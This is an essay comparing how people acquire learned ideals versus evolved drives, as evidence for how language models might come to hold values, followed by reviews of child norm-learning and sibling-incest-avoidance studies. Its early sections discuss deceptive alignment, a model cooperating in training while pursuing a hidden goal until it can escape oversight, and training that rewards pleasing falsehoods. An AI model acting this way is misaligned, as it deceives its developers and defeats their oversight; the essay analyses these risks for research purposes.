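# Learned Norms and Ideals in People as Evidence about How Language Models Acquire Values

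## The argument from human ideals to language models

People have to learn some of their motives but not others. A newborn likes sugar and spits out anything bitter without being taught. Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, traces both reactions to natural selection, which turns a response into an instinct when it is useful in generation after generation. The liking for sugar is a drive, a motivation that develops without teaching and responds to fixed cues. A vow of honesty is a learned commitment, meaning a norm, ideal or goal that someone takes up from others through language, teaching or example and comes to hold as their own. Before making such a vow, a person has to learn what a lie is, how it differs from a mistake or a joke, and why other people mind.

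The difference between drives and learned commitments matters to people who study artificial intelligence because it bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from text. Developers want these models to be honest and kind. They cannot write honesty in as a line of code, so they train the model to be honest and hope it stays honest in situations the training never covered. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on which kind of human motive one takes as the precedent. Drives are a discouraging precedent, because natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet their descendants use contraception. Some writers think learned commitments are the better comparison, because a model, like a person who takes a vow, learns what honesty means before anyone trains it to act honestly. This is concept-first value formation, in which a learner understands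 a goal before coming to pursue it. In drive-first value formation, the learner has the motivations before it can understand what selection favoured them for.

### Why natural selection worked through proxies

Natural selection favors traits that increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Hardly anyone pursues this fitness as a goal. People eat because they like tasty food. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, tastiness used to go along with nutrition and genetic success. It is a proxy, meaning something that usually accompanies the real target and that the learner pursues in its place. For foragers, sweetness meant ripe fruit or honey, and so calories. In a supermarket, sweetness is a much poorer guide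 to what the body needs, but people still like it.

Yudkowsky argues that selection for fitness produced creatures who want other things, so training a model for kindness may well produce a model that wants other things too. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope replied that natural selection could not have made people want fitness. Genes shape a person's values only indirectly, by setting up the brain's learning process and fixing which experiences the brain treats as rewarding. The values themselves develop over a lifetime of learning. For selection to favour people who cared about fitness, some people would have needed the concept of fitness, and some genetic variants would have had to make those people value it more. No forager had the concept, so selection could only act on variants with simpler effects, such as making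 sweet things pleasant or babies appealing. Pope compares getting from there to a love of fitness with landing a plane at a particular airport when one can shape only the fuselage, at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

Pope also disputes that the modern sweet tooth is a case of a mind going wrong outside its training environment. A child who loves ice cream has eaten ice cream, and her brain has rewarded her for it. She is a new learner with new data and old reward settings, not one who finished learning and then met something new. Pope therefore draws only a modest lesson from the example, that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He grants that this is hard, since developers often use reward functions that were themselves learned and whose exact shape they do not know.

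It would be hard for genes to access even the concepts that people do have, as Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argued in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022). The brain learns concepts such as death and family, and where and how it encodes them differs from person to person. Similarly, an engineer cannot say before training which part of an artificial network will come to represent trees. The nerve cells of the retina, however, are in predictable places, so genes could wire up a detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. Turner points to people blind from birth, whose brains divide up their functions quite differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. He put the chance that genes access several mental events of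 this kind at about 3%.

One reader of Turner's essay objected that evolution built fear and hunger long before it built the cortex, and that newer concepts come attached to the older circuits because the brain learns them partly by predicting bodily signals. Imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off fear. *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022) makes a related argument from behaviour genetics, that accounts like Turner's and Pope's understate how much of our values we inherit. Both objections may be right without much harm to the narrower point that genes cannot attach a motive to an idea nobody has, though they may tilt people towards ideas they already have.

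### What pretraining changes

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. An internal representation of honesty helps the model predict what a witness will say next, or how a friend will react to being lied to, so this training tends to produce one. Fine-tuning then trains the model to behave in chosen ways. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which LessWrong's *RLHF* page defines as using people's evaluations of the model's outputs as the training signal, in place of labelled data. Both stages rely on gradient descent, which changes the model's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps in whatever direction would have improved the score on the examples at hand.

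David Wheaton built an argument on this order of events in a 2023 essay. His subject was deceptive alignment, a scenario in which a model acquires some goal other than the one its developers intend, realizes that it is in training, and cooperates until it can escape oversight and pursue its own goal. Wheaton put the probability of this below 1% for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, on the assumption that developers build them much as they build chatbots. The scenario has four ingredients. The model must pursue goals; it must care about results beyond the current training episode; it must understand what its developers intend; and it must know that it is a model in training. For Wheaton nearly everything depends on the order in which these arrive. He takes the intended goal to be following directions within ethical limits, and reasons as follows:

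1. Pretraining supplies the concepts of following directions and of ethical limits, because human writing is full of both. It supplies no long-term goals, since each prediction earns its own score and a model gains nothing by doing worse on one word to do better on a later one.
2. Fine-tuning therefore begins with a learner that can already represent what its developers want. They can also simply tell it, in the prompt.
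3. On some training examples a model that pursued a proxy would behave differently from one that pursued the intended goal, and would score worse. The deceptive scenario presupposes such examples, because a model whose own goal never led it to act differently would have nothing to hide.
4. On those examples gradient descent pushes the model towards the intended goal. It only has to point the model's behaviour at a concept that is already there, and there is no advantage in building and keeping a separate proxy.
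5. Goals that reach far into the future are hard to train and come later, by which time the model has had many chances to settle on the intended goal.

The model's concept of the ethical limits need not be perfect. If the model aims at a slightly wrong concept, it cannot be pretending, because it has no other idea of the limits and, as far as it can tell, is doing what its developers want. Wherever the mistake shows in its behaviour, the model scores lower, and training improves the concept. A model whose goal is to make paperclips can use the same slightly wrong concept to appear obedient, and can keep learning about the intended goal without ever adopting it. The dangerous case is therefore one in which a model acquires a proxy goal before it understands the intended one. This is roughly what happened to our ancestors, who desired sugar before they had any concept of evolutionary fitness.

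The argument depends heavily on which concept training points the model toward. A pretrained model has a concept of honesty, but it also has a concept of what people will accept as honest. If raters sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood, a model that follows the second concept will score higher, and its prior knowledge of honesty does not stop gradient descent from settling there. Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward as a separate danger. That is fair in an essay about deceptive alignment, but not for a reader who wants to conclude that models will come to value honesty. The text that teaches a model about honesty is also full of flatterers and double agents, so the model learns from it what it would need to deceive. Wheaton's view that pretraining gives a model little occasion to learn about its own situation is also less plausible now that so much of the web is about AI.

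He limits the argument to fields with plenty of pretraining data and accepts that robots may be different. Even within those limits, his estimate is far from a consensus. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in the talk *How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (2022) that deceptive alignment is the default outcome.

### The grandchildren objection

A later forum post, *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, contrasts language model training with evolution. Natural selection could not directly strengthen a desire for genetic fitness in humans because they had no concept of it. A language model already has some understanding of kindness, which training could in principle strengthen. The post suggests that fine-tuning might do this by reinforcing whatever process inside the model produced an output that raters liked. If the model was playing a kind character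 at the time, its kindness is strengthened. But if a clever model worked out the approved answer for reasons of its own, training reinforces that reasoning and leaves the kindness unchanged. The post therefore favors starting moral training while the model is still fairly weak.

A commenter answered that our ancestors did have a concept very close to fitness. They could count their children and grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. Surviving grandchildren are an excellent proxy, much better than sweetness, and yet selection did not make them anybody's ruling aim. The commenter reported feeling a little warmer about having a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse about having a hundred, and said that a liking for books did far more to shape an ordinary day. Replace all those motives with a simple counter of grandchildren, the commenter argued, and the same person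 would leave more descendants. If having the concept were what mattered, people would have evolved to plan for grandchildren directly. The commenter then offered four guesses about what prevented it, and asked how each would carry over to machines:

- Planning takes effort. Working out how a friendship within the tribe might one day lead to more grandchildren may not have repaid the thinking. Models have limited computing power for planning too.
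- Our ancestors may not have been intelligent enough to plan so far ahead. Current models have this limitation, the commenter thought, though later ones may not.
- Evolution adapts existing machinery and may have been stuck with older drives. Training might often work the same way.
- The route from genes to goals is so roundabout that small genetic changes may be unable to produce some goals at all. A model's weights stand much closer to its concepts, although the distance grows if the model thinks at length or goes on learning while in use.

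The commenter expected these effects together to give RLHF-trained models unreliable proxies for the intended goal, though perhaps slightly less unreliable than those that people learn.

In reply, the post's author listed the conditions selection would have needed. People would have had to want fitness at least occasionally, make plans based on that wish, carry them out, and succeed, and genes would have had to be able to strengthen the whole tendency. The first condition failed for fitness itself, because people did not want it. They may have wanted grandchildren, in which case the process failed later, because people did not carry out their plans or the plans did not work. The author conceded that this makes the theory consistent with the evidence but not a better explanation than its rivals.

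That concession seems right, and it weakens the argument, because having the concept cannot be enough. How serious this is for language models depends on which of the four guesses mattered most, and the exchange does not settle that. If the main cause was evolution's tendency to reuse old machinery, models may have the same problem. Turner's argument favours a different cause, the indirect route from genes to goals, and models are better placed there. On his account, a genome could not find "grandchildren" in a brain, even though every adult had the idea.

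It also suggests that natural selection may be the wrong thing to compare with fine-tuning. A parent can teach a child to be honest without finding honesty in the child's neurons, because she can use the word and rely on the child's own learning. Pope matches the genome to the code that runs a model's training, and the connections in a person's brain to the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes weights, so its human counterpart would be upbringing, education and persuasion. On this comparison, ideals that people acquired from those sources are better evidence about language models than evolved tastes, such as a liking for sugar.

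### Four premises

Wheaton's own argument is about gradient descent and needs no facts about people. The analogy with human ideals is a separate line of support. Written out, it has four premises:

1. People learn the concept of an ideal before they pursue it.
2. The concept then becomes a motive, so that people pursue the ideal as they understand it.
3. Motives that form in this way generalize more faithfully than drives do.
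4. Language models resemble people in the respects that make the other three true.

None of these is obvious. Children say sorry, share and recite prayers well before they can explain why, so in some cases the habit may come before the concept. A person can also understand honesty without caring about it. Someone may tell the truth because lies get found out or because approval feels good, and may then lie when nobody is looking. The AI researchers Beren Millidge and Steven Byrnes have each proposed an account of what in the brain turns a learned idea into a motive. If the answer is some inborn reward that models lack, the resemblance between people and models fails at a point the argument depends on. A child also learns about honesty while living among people her lies can hurt, and a model does not. Experiments that train models on written principles provide more direct evidence about the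 resemblance than any human case can, but they reveal little about whether ideals last over decades or through large social changes, and the only record of that comes from people.

### Three standards of faithfulness

The claim that ideals generalize more faithfully than drives is meaningless without a standard of faithfulness. A commitment generalizes faithfully when it is carried into a new situation as that standard requires. Three possible standards are what the teacher intended, the norm as its holder understands it, and the function that led the norm or drive to spread.

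A girl's parents teach her not to take what belongs to other people. They are thinking of her brother's toys and the sweets in the corner shop. At fifteen she discovers that she can copy a friend's music for free, and that the friend still has it afterwards.

Her parents' intention may not cover copying, since they may never have thought about it. The best one can do then is ask what they would have said. Parents who play in a band would probably say that she should pay. Parents with a drawer full of home-taped cassettes might be surprised by the question. If the parents' intention is the standard, the same download can break the rule in one family and be acceptable in the other, even though both taught the lesson in the same words.

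Whether she has broken the rule as she understands it depends on what she means by "take" and "belongs". She has taken nothing if taking something means that the owner no longer has it, but she has taken something if a song belongs to the musician in the sense that the musician decides who gets a copy. She could honestly hold either reading. If she holds the first, she can copy music and still keep the rule as she understands it, even if her parents are appalled. She would be unfaithful by this standard if she believed that copying is taking and did it anyway, or if she changed her mind about what "take" means just when she wanted the album.

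The function of the rule is harder to identify. If norms against theft spread because they prevented fights over possessions, copying music doesn't interfere with their function, since it leaves everyone's possessions where they were. If the norms spread because people work harder when they can keep what they earn, copying may undermine that function, depending on whether it reduces what musicians earn. Judging copying by the rule's function therefore requires knowing why the norms spread and how copying affects musicians' earnings, and people who accept the rule wholeheartedly may know neither.

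Drives can be judged by only one of the standards, which is function. Nobody taught the newborn to like sugar, and the liking has no content for the newborn to understand or misunderstand. A fair comparison therefore judges both drives and ideals by function. It would be unfair to judge the sweet tooth by its function, where it does badly in a world of soft drinks, but a vow of honesty by the holder's own understanding, where it has a much better chance. Ideals may still do better when both are judged by function, but that isn't true by definition.

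Developers of language models care most about the first standard, what the teacher intended. Wheaton's model has a slightly wrong idea of the ethical limits, so when it follows its own understanding it departs from what its developers intended. He expects training to correct the error, and it may do so for the examples that training includes. But the error could remain in a case as new to the model as copied music is to the girl, and nothing in the model's earlier behaviour would have revealed it.

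For each of the seven human cases that follow, there is evidence of both what people had learned and what they did when circumstances changed or they were tempted. Some of the cases count against the argument. They are not a random sample of human ideals, so the share that turn out well can't be used to estimate how often ideals in general turn out well.

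## Children learning the rules of an invented game

It is hard to tell whether a four-year-old understood sharing before she began to share, because her parents began teaching her both long before a psychologist could observe her. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing games with rules that no child has seen before. The experimenter then knows when and from whom a child learned a rule, and can observe what the child does with it a few minutes later.

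### A puppet that plays wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught German two- and three-year-olds a game called "daxing". The player put a building block on a Styrofoam board and pushed it with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter at the end. The experimenter also lifted one side of the board, so that the block slid into the gutter by itself, and treated this as a mistake. The child then had a turn. Next, Max, a hand puppet worked by a second experimenter, announced that he was going to dax and lifted the board.

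Each child also went through a comparison condition with other objects. The experimenter showed two actions as equally good and named neither. Max said only that he would show the child something, and did an action that would have been a mistake if the experimenter had set up a game. A child who simply disliked the action should have objected in both conditions.

Twenty-four two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds took part. The researchers separated normative protests, in which the child spoke of a right or wrong way ("It does not go like this!"), from orders such as "Take the stick!" Three-year-olds made more normative protests when Max broke a rule than when there was no rule to break. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in normative protests. When the researchers also counted orders, children across the two ages objected more when Max broke a rule.

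A second experiment was more demanding because this time every child learned the rule. Twenty-four three-year-olds first built with some blocks in the ordinary way. They then learned a game that used one block, half red and half blue, as a die. A player could post a block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max then came in and built with the blocks. He had said beforehand either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. Children protested much more when he had said he was playing. Leaving aside stable differences between children, his announcement accounted for 49% of the variation in normative protest, and 70% when orders were included. Another 24 two-year-olds played a simplified version. They made almost no normative protests, but when orders were included, they too objected more if Max had said he was playing, and the announcement accounted for 23% of the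 variation.

These children had learned a rule that applied only to those who joined the game. The experimenter never told them what to do about a puppet who wanted to build instead. They worked out that limit themselves and generalized the rule as the experimenter intended. The other children's silence is harder to interpret. In warm-up games, Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, and the children who corrected him then were also more likely to protest later. So some of the silent children may have noticed the later mistake but been too shy to mention it.

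Protest is also an indirect measure of commitment. It shows what a child expects of Max, but *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) questions how much it can reveal about her understanding of norms. Protest does not show why she would follow the rule herself. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) point out that earlier studies had not ruled out other motives for following conventions. A child who pushes the block with the bat because that is how daxing is done looks the same as a child who does it to please the man with the puppet.

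Another objection is that games are poor evidence of how children learn social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, and that children playing freely treat norms as things to negotiate, not as a code. This objection has some merit. Someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, whereas someone who lies has still made a statement, and a child gives up nothing by daxing correctly. But three-year-olds also protest when someone destroys or steals another person's property, as Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) report in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, and they seem to know that rules about harm apply to more people than game rules do. They criticize members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking an arbitrary game rule, but hold both to the rules about harm.

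### Rules that nobody taught

In the daxing game, the adult named the correct action and made clear which one was a mistake. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed this normative language. They showed young three-year-olds new actions and varied whether the adult behaved like a teacher and whether the adult treated the action as familiar. Behaving like a teacher made no difference. Children inferred a rule when the adult treated the action as familiar, but not when the adult seemed to be making it up on the spot.

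In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler, Julia Heinz and Michael Tomasello, three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take some junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. The stranger explained nothing. The children still copied the action and protested when someone else later used the objects differently, unless the stranger had marked the action as an accident. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* describes the children as inferring norms where adults see none, which the researchers call promiscuous normativity.

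This counts against the simple form of the claim that norms arrive through language, because the children learned the snail-shell rule from one look, without anyone putting it into words. But they could already talk, and had presumably heard a great deal about how things are done and not done. The experiment shows that a child who already has the idea of a right way to do things can pick up a particular rule without words. It can't show whether she could have got the general idea without language, so language may still be necessary for that.

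The result also shows that an example can teach children a rule that nobody meant to teach. The children were wrong about what the stranger intended, but their readiness to infer a rule may still have been useful. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that jumping to rules helps children absorb the enormous number of practices in their culture, and that benefit outweighs a few false beliefs about snail shells. Children are also selective about which rules they accept. In another experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule when every player had agreed to it, but not when somebody dissented, even if 90% were in favour.

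Older children and adults also infer what is right from what is usual. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) collects several examples. Children aged 4 to 13 who were told that a group commonly listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that it was not allowed. Adults in 30 European countries tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they thought it was. If language models have a similar tendency, they will learn norms from text about what people do as well as text about what people should do, and the two often conflict.

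### How far a rule reaches

A child who has seen a rule applied a few times still has to decide what else it covers. The philosopher Shaun Nichols treats this as a problem of statistical inference. The learner has several candidate rules in mind. For each one she asks how likely the examples would be if that were the rule, and combines the answer with how plausible the rule seemed beforehand. The size principle supplies the likelihood:

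P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)^n

Here n is the number of examples. The formula assumes that each example is a random draw from the cases the rule covers. A broad rule covers more cases, so any particular set of examples is less likely under it.

Suppose a girl's parents scold her for spilling juice, dropping a wrapper and treading mud into the hall. One possible rule is that she must not make a mess, which we can suppose covers four kinds of case, those three and drawing on the wall. A broader rule is that she must not let the house be messy. This covers eight, because it also forbids walking past each of the four messes when somebody else has made it. If each example is equally likely to be any of the cases a rule covers, the three examples have a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad one. They therefore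 favour the narrow rule 8 to 1.

If the two rules seemed equally likely at first, the girl should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. Both rules forbid drawing on the wall, so she will think that is wrong even though nobody has mentioned it. Only the broad rule requires her to deal with her brother's spilt juice, so she should think there is about an 11% chance that walking past it is wrong. After a single scolding the figure would have been 33%, and after five of the same kind it would be 3%. More examples of the same kind make her more confident that the rule covers only cases like them. One scolding for walking past a spill would reverse this, because she could not be scolded for that under the narrow rule.

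Heyes describes Nichols and his colleagues as combining models of this type with experiments on people. They argue that such learning could explain why people tend to read a rule as forbidding an act rather than requiring an outcome, why they assume that whatever nobody has prohibited is allowed, and why they react differently to breaches of morality and of convention. The learner needs some rich concepts to start with, including agent, intention and cause, but no specifically moral ones.

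If her parents wanted a tidy house, the girl with the juice reasoned well but still got their rule wrong. They scolded her for the messes they saw her make, so their examples were not a random sample of what the rule forbids. Developers could make the same mistake with a language model. If every example of dishonesty in the training data is a false statement, a learner that reasons as the girl did will conclude that misleading silences are fine. Fine-tuning may or may not follow the size principle, but skewed examples can mislead any learner that has to infer the rule from them.

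Prior understanding can make up for some of this. If the girl had first thought the broad rule eight times as plausible as the narrow one, the three scoldings would have left her undecided. A child who already knows what "tidy" means, and hears her parents use the word, has a reason to favor the broad rule from the start. Probably the best argument for learning the concept first is that it gives the learner a sensible guess about cases the examples leave out, provided she starts with the concept her teachers have in mind.

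The snail shell case shows that a child may need prior expectations to generalize a rule from one example. The size principle determines how far a rule extends once the learner assumes there is one, but it gives little guidance from a single example. If anything, it should make a child cautious, since a rule that binds only this stranger covers fewer cases than one that binds everybody. The three-year-olds still applied the rule to other people, so they must already have expected practices of this kind to be general. Schmidt and Rakoczy trace a simpler form of this expectation to about the first birthday, when infants expect different people to call an object by the same name but do not expect them to share the same tastes.

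### What the child brings

The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argue that natural selection gave people mechanisms for learning and following norms. In their 2006 model, one inborn mechanism detects signs of a norm and infers what it requires. Another stores the norm and motivates the person to follow it for its own sake and to punish people who break it. Culture supplies the content, such as whether cousins may marry or who has to wear a hat. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed that such mechanisms could have evolved once human groups had norms and punished people who broke them. People who learned the local rules quickly would have done better, and selection would have favoured genes that made this learning easier.

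*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) compared people's behaviour towards others with what members of their society thought was right, in eight very different societies. Adults behaved in line with these judgments. In middle childhood, children in all eight societies became responsive to newly introduced norms in a similar way, and differences between societies in how children treated others developed over the same period. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) took the same approach with 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. These children also began to punish selfishness towards other people in middle childhood, and this developed similarly across the societies.

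In the daxing game, three-year-olds understand a new rule well enough to correct a puppet that breaks it. Several years later, children become responsive to norms about how to treat other people, where compliance can mean giving something up. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the order is consistent with the view that understanding comes before commitment. It also suggests that understanding alone does not quickly produce commitment.

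Heyes does not think any of this requires inborn machinery for norms. All societies have to get people to cooperate, and they may have reached similar solutions using the same general-purpose minds. Reading is also important in many societies, but it is too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for it. Children's early grasp of norms would be good evidence for inborn machinery only if they had too little opportunity to learn about norms by then, but adults constantly reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and in how they react to other people.

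On Heyes's account, young children start with kinds of learning that other animals share. They repeat what has earned them smiles and hugs, like what is familiar, and dislike surprises. Only later, largely through conversation, do they think explicitly about what others expect and what is required. Culture thus gives them both the norms and a way of thinking about them. Heyes points out that children use more words like "must" and "should" when their parents do. At three, children in China are more likely to help someone they have seen helping others, while in Germany this tendency appears at five.

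Heyes therefore reads the protest experiments differently. She thinks that when the puppet Max does something unexpected, the child feels uncomfortable and anticipates losing the approval that usually follows when everyone does as the adult did. The child says "No!" or "must" because she has found that these words change what people do. Heyes proposes testing this by making the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's, or by rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what adults do. If Heyes is right, the protests should fade in the first case and reverse in the second.

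The daxing experiments are some evidence against Heyes's account. In the version with the die, Max did the same thing in both conditions, and building is the most familiar thing to do with blocks, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why children objected only after he had said he would dax. Heyes could reply that the children had learned to expect certain movements after the word "dax" and were surprised when Max built instead. That may be so, but an expectation about what people do once they have said they are playing is already quite close to a rule. Her account is more persuasive about the snail shell, where a child saw one person do one odd thing once and had no evidence that anyone else approved of it.

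Experiments with babies, who have had very little time to learn, have not settled the matter. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who had watched one character help a climber up a hill and another get in the way preferred to reach for the helper. Many people took this as a sign of an inborn moral sense, but the result has not held up well. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues describe a coordinated attempt with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories, where about 49% chose the helper, as expected by chance.

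Some evidence still suggests that infants prefer helpful characters. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, note that a pooled analysis of the literature finds this preference even when it includes the failed replications. In their own online experiments, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. But the infants showed no reliable preference when a puppet behaved out of character once and then acted consistently four times. In any case, as Schmidt and Rakoczy observe, liking a helpful puppet is different from thinking that puppets ought to help.

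A more relevant study, *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tests whether babies connect copying a group's arbitrary action with the group's approval. Its first author, Moritz Köster, said in a press release on the science news service idw that babies already know one should behave as the group does, even when they have seen the action only twice. That is surprisingly early, but it does not decide between the two camps, because babies experience approval and disapproval from birth and have had months to learn what tends to bring each.

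Most researchers hold a view somewhere between Heyes and the nativists, but the argument about language models has a problem whichever side is nearer the truth. If children have inborn equipment that turns a norm they have understood into something they want to follow, then understanding comes first, but a model may lack any equivalent equipment. If Heyes is right, children learn from reward and frequency, much as models do in training, but they comply out of habit for years before they have any explicit concept of what others expect, which is not concept-first value formation. Her account also includes a heightened, genetically inherited sensitivity to social rewards, similar to what Steven Byrnes calls Approval Reward, and models may lack that as well. It does allow the concept to come first later, when someone who can already think in terms of rules hears about a new one and decides to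 adopt it.

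## Avoiding sex with siblings: an inherited aversion and a taught prohibition

Most people have two reasons not to marry a brother or sister: the idea disgusts them, and they have learned that it is wrong. The disgust may be a drive, while the prohibition is a learned commitment. Both help to prevent close relatives from having children, who would be less healthy on average because they are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. A drive and a norm seldom overlap this closely, so this case is useful for comparing how each affects behavior in situations that are new to it. The comparison only works if the disgust develops without teaching, which researchers have debated for more than a century.

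In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish anthropologist, proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other. The aversion doesn't depend on recognizing relatives, but it would have prevented most inbreeding because children who grew up together were usually siblings. Westermarck also thought that the taboo came from the aversion, because people condemned what disgusted them and eventually made laws against it. Sigmund Freud thought instead that people naturally desire their relatives and that the taboo keeps them from acting on that desire. According to Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, few scholars still found Westermarck's idea plausible by 1920, but it regained support from the late 1960s.

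### Two cues of kinship

A child cannot see who shares her genes. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that the brain relies on two cues. One is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, a cue that only the older of two siblings can have about the other. The other is the number of years two children live together while growing up. On this model, the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, and a high estimate increases both generosity towards that person and disgust at the thought of sex with them. When the newborn cue is present, years together should matter little.

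On this account, sensitivity to the cues must be inborn, because a child could learn which cues indicate relatedness only if she already knew who her relatives were. This agrees fairly well with Alex Turner's argument that genes cannot attach a motive to a learned concept such as "sibling" but can attach one to something easier to detect. However, "my mother is looking after a new baby" is quite complicated to detect, and if genes can attach a motive to it, they have more access to what people perceive than Turner's argument suggests.

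More than 600 people, mostly young adults, took part in the tests. They reported how long they had lived with each sibling before age 18, whether they had lived together since the sibling's birth, and whether they were certain they had the same mother. Some then counted the favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and rated how willing they were to donate a kidney to them. Others rated how disgusting they found it to imagine sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts by strangers, including sex between a brother and sister, from least to most wrong.

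When the newborn cue was absent, years together correlated with altruism at 0.41, with moral opposition to incest at 0.38, and with two measures of disgust at 0.33 and 0.24. When the cue was present, all four correlations were close to zero or slightly negative. The contrast was statistically weakest for moral opposition, which was based on only 74 people. In 128 pairs where an older sibling reported on a younger one, the newborn cue still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for years together, but years together barely predicted it after they controlled for the cue. These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation between people.

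Years spent with a sibling of the same sex did not predict disapproval of incest, though they should have if the explanation were that traditional families stay together longer and also disapprove more of incest.

*Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003) bears more directly on the role of concepts. The researchers had 186 Californian students rank the 19 acts. (The moral rankings in the 2007 paper appear to come from the same students, so they are not a second confirmation.) Among the 112 students with an opposite-sex sibling, moral opposition to sibling incest correlated with years lived together at 0.29 and with relatedness at 0.18, but the link with relatedness vanished once the researchers controlled for years together. The students themselves reported whether their siblings were full, half, step or adoptive, so the measure of relatedness also reflected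 what they believed, and that belief did not help predict their moral opposition beyond what years together already predicted.

Thirteen of the students had only step or adoptive siblings of the opposite sex. They knew these siblings were not blood relatives, but the years they had lived together still correlated with their moral opposition at 0.61. With a sample of 13, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

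In the 2007 data, beliefs about kinship did affect generosity: people with older siblings were more generous to those they believed to be closer relatives, even when they had lived with them for equally long. Lieberman and colleagues also found that moral opposition to sibling incest depended largely on something other than co-residence. Living together made the disapproval stronger. Students who had lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest at 11.5 on average, where 19 was the worst act on the list, compared with 9.4 for those who never had. In the same survey, students with one opposite-sex sibling ranked robbing a bank at 8.2, so the students who had grown up apart from their siblings evidently disapproved of incest too, and most of them had presumably learned to.

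Results from other studies are less consistent. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, surveyed Chinese students and analysed 322 whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. Among the 75 men who lacked the newborn cue, most of them younger brothers, aversion was stronger when the age gap was under three years, which should mean closer contact in early childhood. The age gap made no difference to the other men or to any of the women. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016) reports that time spent living with an opposite-sex sibling did not have the expected effect, though the sample was small.

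Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults recruited through online notices. About 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, and it was more common between half- and step-siblings than between full siblings. People who had lived in closer proximity to a sibling reported less sexual contact, but this link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for disgust, sexual interest and more than a dozen other factors. This is weak evidence against Westermarck, who thought proximity works by changing how people feel, because adjusting for those feelings would remove the effect he predicted. The newborn cue made no difference even before the adjustments, which is a bigger problem for Lieberman's model. However, about half of the incidents involved coercion or a large age gap, so many of them reveal little about the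 respondent's own aversion.

### Unrelated children who grow up together

If the aversion responds to living together, unrelated children who grow up together should develop it too. Until the middle of the twentieth century, many families in northern Taiwan adopted or bought a baby girl and raised her as their son's future wife. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, calls these minor marriages. In a major marriage, the bride was an adult and usually met her husband on their wedding day. Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages, largely from registers kept under Japanese colonial rule. Women adopted early by their future husbands' families had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce.

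A girl's age at arrival also mattered. Women who had joined the family before their first birthday had 185 births per thousand years of marriage, compared with 229 for those who had arrived at three and 265 for those who had arrived at ten. Fertility was similarly low in marriages where the girl had arrived before her future husband was born. Wolf concluded that the important factor is the younger partner's age when the couple first meet.

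Critics have suggested other explanations. The families may have treated the girls worse than their own sons, and minor marriages had low status. Another critic, Dwight Read, says that the couple grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the wedding that they were not. If so, their parents were suddenly asking them to break a taboo, and thinking of each other as siblings may have put them off more than the years together did.

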